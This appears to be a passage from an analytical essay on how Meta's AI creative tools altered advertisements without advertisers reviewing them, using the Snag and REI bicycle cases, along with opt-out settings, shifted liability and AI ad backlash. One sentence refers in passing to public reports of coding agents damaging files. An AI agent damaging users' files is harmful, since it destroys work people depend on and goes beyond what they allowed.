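Meta didn't respond to Parisi, but a spokesperson gave a general statement for Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). She confirmed that Meta runs AI creative tests "with a small share of ad impressions" and said advertisers can opt out in their account settings. She would not discuss Snag's case on the record. Her confirmation that Meta runs such tests makes Read's account more believable, but it doesn't establish what happened to the models' bodies or skin colour, or whether Snag's opt-out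 covered the tests.

An altered version of an advertisement can reach many people even if it is a small share of what is shown. If an advertisement appeared a million times and 5% of those appearances used an altered version, that version would be shown 50,000 times.

The two accounts of Snag's experience differ on when the problem began and how it ended. Parisi's article, from late February, says Read noticed the problem about a month earlier, while Marketing Brew dates the first alterations to the previous summer. Read may have seen a few odd pictures in the summer and a wave of complaints in January. The endings are harder to reconcile. Read told Parisi that Meta had got in touch and said the feature was now off for all advertisers. According to Marketing Brew, Snag asked Meta to turn off the tests for its own account, and Meta did so. Meta's statement in April that companies could opt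 out suggests that the tests were still running for others.

Ashley Banks, an executive at an agency that works with both Meta and TikTok, told Parisi that she had not seen other AI-generated advertisements run without the advertiser's consent. But she confirmed that the platforms switch on many AI features automatically and advertisers have to untick "a lot of tiny menus" to avoid them. Without Meta's records, it isn't possible to tell whether Snag missed one of those menus, the tests had a separate switch, or a switch failed.

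A stronger case came in June, when the American outdoor retailer REI advertised a bicycle made by the French brand Van Rysel. Van Rysel had hired the fitness model Amity Rockwell for a photo shoot and given REI a picture of her beside the bicycle. PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026) reports that in the version that appeared on Instagram, an extra pair of handlebars stuck out of the saddle, a crank arm was missing, the writing on the frame was illegible, and the disc brakes were on the wrong side of the wheel.

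The advertisement ran for about a week while people shared the picture on Reddit and Instagram. REI removed it on 22 June and told the magazine Fast Company that Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI personalisation tool, which had altered the picture. REI said it had since taken steps to opt out of the tool.

Rockwell said publicly that she had posed for a real photo shoot. TechSpot's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* reports that Van Rysel's North American branch confirmed this and said it had not made the later images. That leaves Meta's software or something at REI as the possible source of the alteration. REI's statement is the only direct evidence that Meta's software was responsible, although Meta does not seem to have disputed this in its reply about the mistakes, which AdExchanger reported.

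Anyone who knows what a bicycle looks like could have recognized the errors in this advertisement. In the reviewing experiments, people did best on physically impossible changes, and this picture had several. But REI did not require anyone on its staff to look at the altered version before it went out. An employee could have checked the live advertisement, but might have seen the original photograph, because REI said that the alteration appeared only in "some of our ads".

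Rockwell had even less control. The software had changed her face along with the product, and she found out when other people tagged her in the viral picture.

### What a switch in the settings controls

In these disputes, advertisers usually argue that they never consented, and platforms reply that the advertisers could have opted out. Both sides may be right about the settings without addressing whether the advertiser approved a particular picture, because the settings let advertisers refuse a type of change but not a specific picture.

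When variation is on by default, nobody is asked to approve the changes before they are published. Remedies that researchers have tried on reviewers, such as planting defects or showing the original instruction on the approval screen, therefore can't increase the share of bad changes caught. Even the most attentive designer could not catch a bad change until it was public.

Advertisers also report that opting out of AI features may not last. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote that when her staff duplicated approved advertisements, AI features came back on and generated new pictures. A Meta spokesperson said in Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) that since March 2026, Meta has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of its Advantage+ creative tools for future campaigns. Kelly's complaint may date from before that change.

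Later complaints suggest that problems remained. Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, quotes Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing as saying in August that Meta could apply new enhancements to advertisements that were already running. For example, if a designer approved a smartwatch advertisement on Monday and Meta introduced a new background feature on Thursday, some customers might see a picture by Friday that she had never seen. Her saved preferences about older features might not cover the new one. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*, other advertisers blamed bugs that switched features on, and one executive said that most of their 15 clients on Meta had been affected.

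Changes of this kind can also affect the terms of a sale. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reports that Bram Van der Hallen, a marketing adviser, found that Meta could take a discount from a shop's website and show it in an advertisement, even if the shop had copied that advertisement from one with promotions turned off. The setting that controlled this was in Commerce Manager, another part of Meta's system, so an owner could check every setting in the original advertisement and still miss it. The quoted post describes what Meta "may" do and doesn't identify a shop that lost money, so it is better evidence that the settings were confusing than that they caused harm.

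AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem; What's A Media Buyer To Do?* reported that when Business Insider asked about REI and similar mistakes, Meta pointed to its terms, which make it "the advertiser's responsibility to review the AI outputs". Advertisers can't review a picture they haven't seen, so these arrangements leave them responsible for changes they don't control.

Meta then made its contract more explicit about responsibility. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) relays a report in the trade magazine Adweek on new terms that Meta scheduled for 30 October. The terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for what the AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself switches on. Earlier wording had tied this responsibility to an advertiser's choice to use the tools. Advertisers accept the new terms by continuing to use Meta's products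 for business. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the contract assigns the blame in advance.

Meta can reasonably reply that advertisers are the ones selling the product, can refuse the features they find, and can advertise elsewhere. Platforms also say that automatic variations improve results, and some clients want far more versions than people can comfortably inspect. One agency head told Marketing Brew that a client's order for 300 pictures and videos grew to 1,000 once his team planned for the different audiences.

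A platform could make minor edits without asking, such as the new background colour Banks showed Parisi, and wait for approval before changing a person or a product. Meta already lets advertisers exclude words from text that its AI writes. PPC Land found no documented equivalent for pictures, such as a way to stop the AI from changing the bicycle. It did find a report that compares how AI versions and originals perform, which may help an advertiser discover a variation, but only after customers have seen it.

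An agency can also inspect what is running and take down the altered versions. At least one has done so, according to Rijo. That limits the damage, but the agency has to pay staff to search for changes it didn't order.

### When people approve it and the public doesn't

McGraw Hill's *AI slop backfires in ads* (2026), a short article from the educational publisher, describes two AI-generated ads that viewers disliked after their release. McDonald's in the Netherlands released a Christmas commercial full of chaotic holiday scenes. The fashion house Valentino posted a video on Instagram in which models climbed out of handbags and human arms twisted into the company's logo. McGraw Hill reports that the companies withdrew the ads after people called the content flat and out of touch.

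The Valentino video and the McDonald's commercial both appear to have been released deliberately. Valentino labelled its video as AI-generated, so viewers can't have been angry about discovering an undisclosed edit. The makers of the McDonald's commercial reported that ten people had worked on it for five weeks. It therefore seems unlikely that somebody approved it without looking, though this doesn't prove that anyone checked every frame.

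More careful inspection would probably have made little difference. A reviewer could have found a badly drawn hand in the McDonald's commercial and sent it back for correction, but viewers might have disliked the corrected version just as much. They objected partly to the result and partly to the use of AI, which closer inspection could not address. The people approving such work may also share the advertising executives' overly optimistic view of how the public feels about AI.

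It isn't clear how much of the reaction was due to AI. A commercial that shows Christmas as a series of disasters might have annoyed people even with real actors. To separate the effect of the script from the effect of using AI, a company would have to show similar audiences filmed and generated versions of the same script. The withdrawals show that both companies decided the campaigns weren't worth defending, but not that most viewers hated them, since people who mildly enjoyed an advertisement rarely write to say so.

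Approval can fail in the same way without AI. In 2026, the English football club Oxford United withdrew a range of merchandise called "United 93". United 93 was also the hijacked flight that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No report has linked AI to the choice of name.

The name was short and fully visible, and it contained no unrequested change. Anyone who approved it saw the same words as the public, but had to recognise the second meaning to catch the problem. Looking at the shirts for longer would not have helped someone who didn't recognise it. Searching for the name online or showing it to a few people outside the club would have worked better.

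Similar mistakes can occur in AI-assisted work. If an agent had suggested the name among fifty others, the club would have had less time to think about each one. But AI isn't necessarily to blame for every embarrassing campaign that used it. Software reportedly introduced the defect at REI into a sound picture the company had supplied, while no software was reported to have been involved in Oxford United's mistake.

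### Which mistakes become news

Like the public reports of coding agents damaging files, these cases can't show how often approval fails. Newspapers don't report the errors that designers catch, such as a second pair of handlebars in a picture that is then deleted. PPC Land reports that nearly two million advertisers use Meta's generative features. A few dozen complaints could mean that serious errors are rare, or just as easily that most advertisers have never seen what the software did to their pictures.

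Reports from individual agencies also don't show how common these problems are, because each covers particular clients with particular settings. Banks had seen no other case of publication without consent among the brands her agency represents, while the executive quoted by EMARKETER said most of 15 clients had experienced the bugs.

The errors that become public are probably the most visible ones. McGraw Hill says that people have become better at spotting AI images, which seems inconsistent with the experiments in which they missed many edits. But an advertisement has far more viewers than a picture in an experiment. If each of 10,000 viewers had a 1% chance of noticing a defect, about 100 would notice it, and one post could alert the rest. One Reddit user listed at least ten structural errors in REI's bicycle. Viewers can therefore find defects that a single reviewer would probably miss,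 but only after publication.

The audience also has to know the product and care enough to complain. Snag's customers call themselves "Snagglers" and know what its models usually look like. Finji's followers noticed that a slideshow didn't look like its work. A company that sells replacement vacuum-cleaner bags may have no such following, so a slightly wrong image of a bag could stay online for months.

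Occasionally a mistake becomes public although someone may have had the chance to stop it. The advertising consultant Jessica Gleim told reporters that Meta's software had proposed pictures for a pyjama brand that turned its pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers. In another case, the software put men at the centre of advertisements for a women-only networking group. EMARKETER describes both as recommendations, which would mean that a person could still refuse them, but AdExchanger says that Meta ran the one for the networking group.
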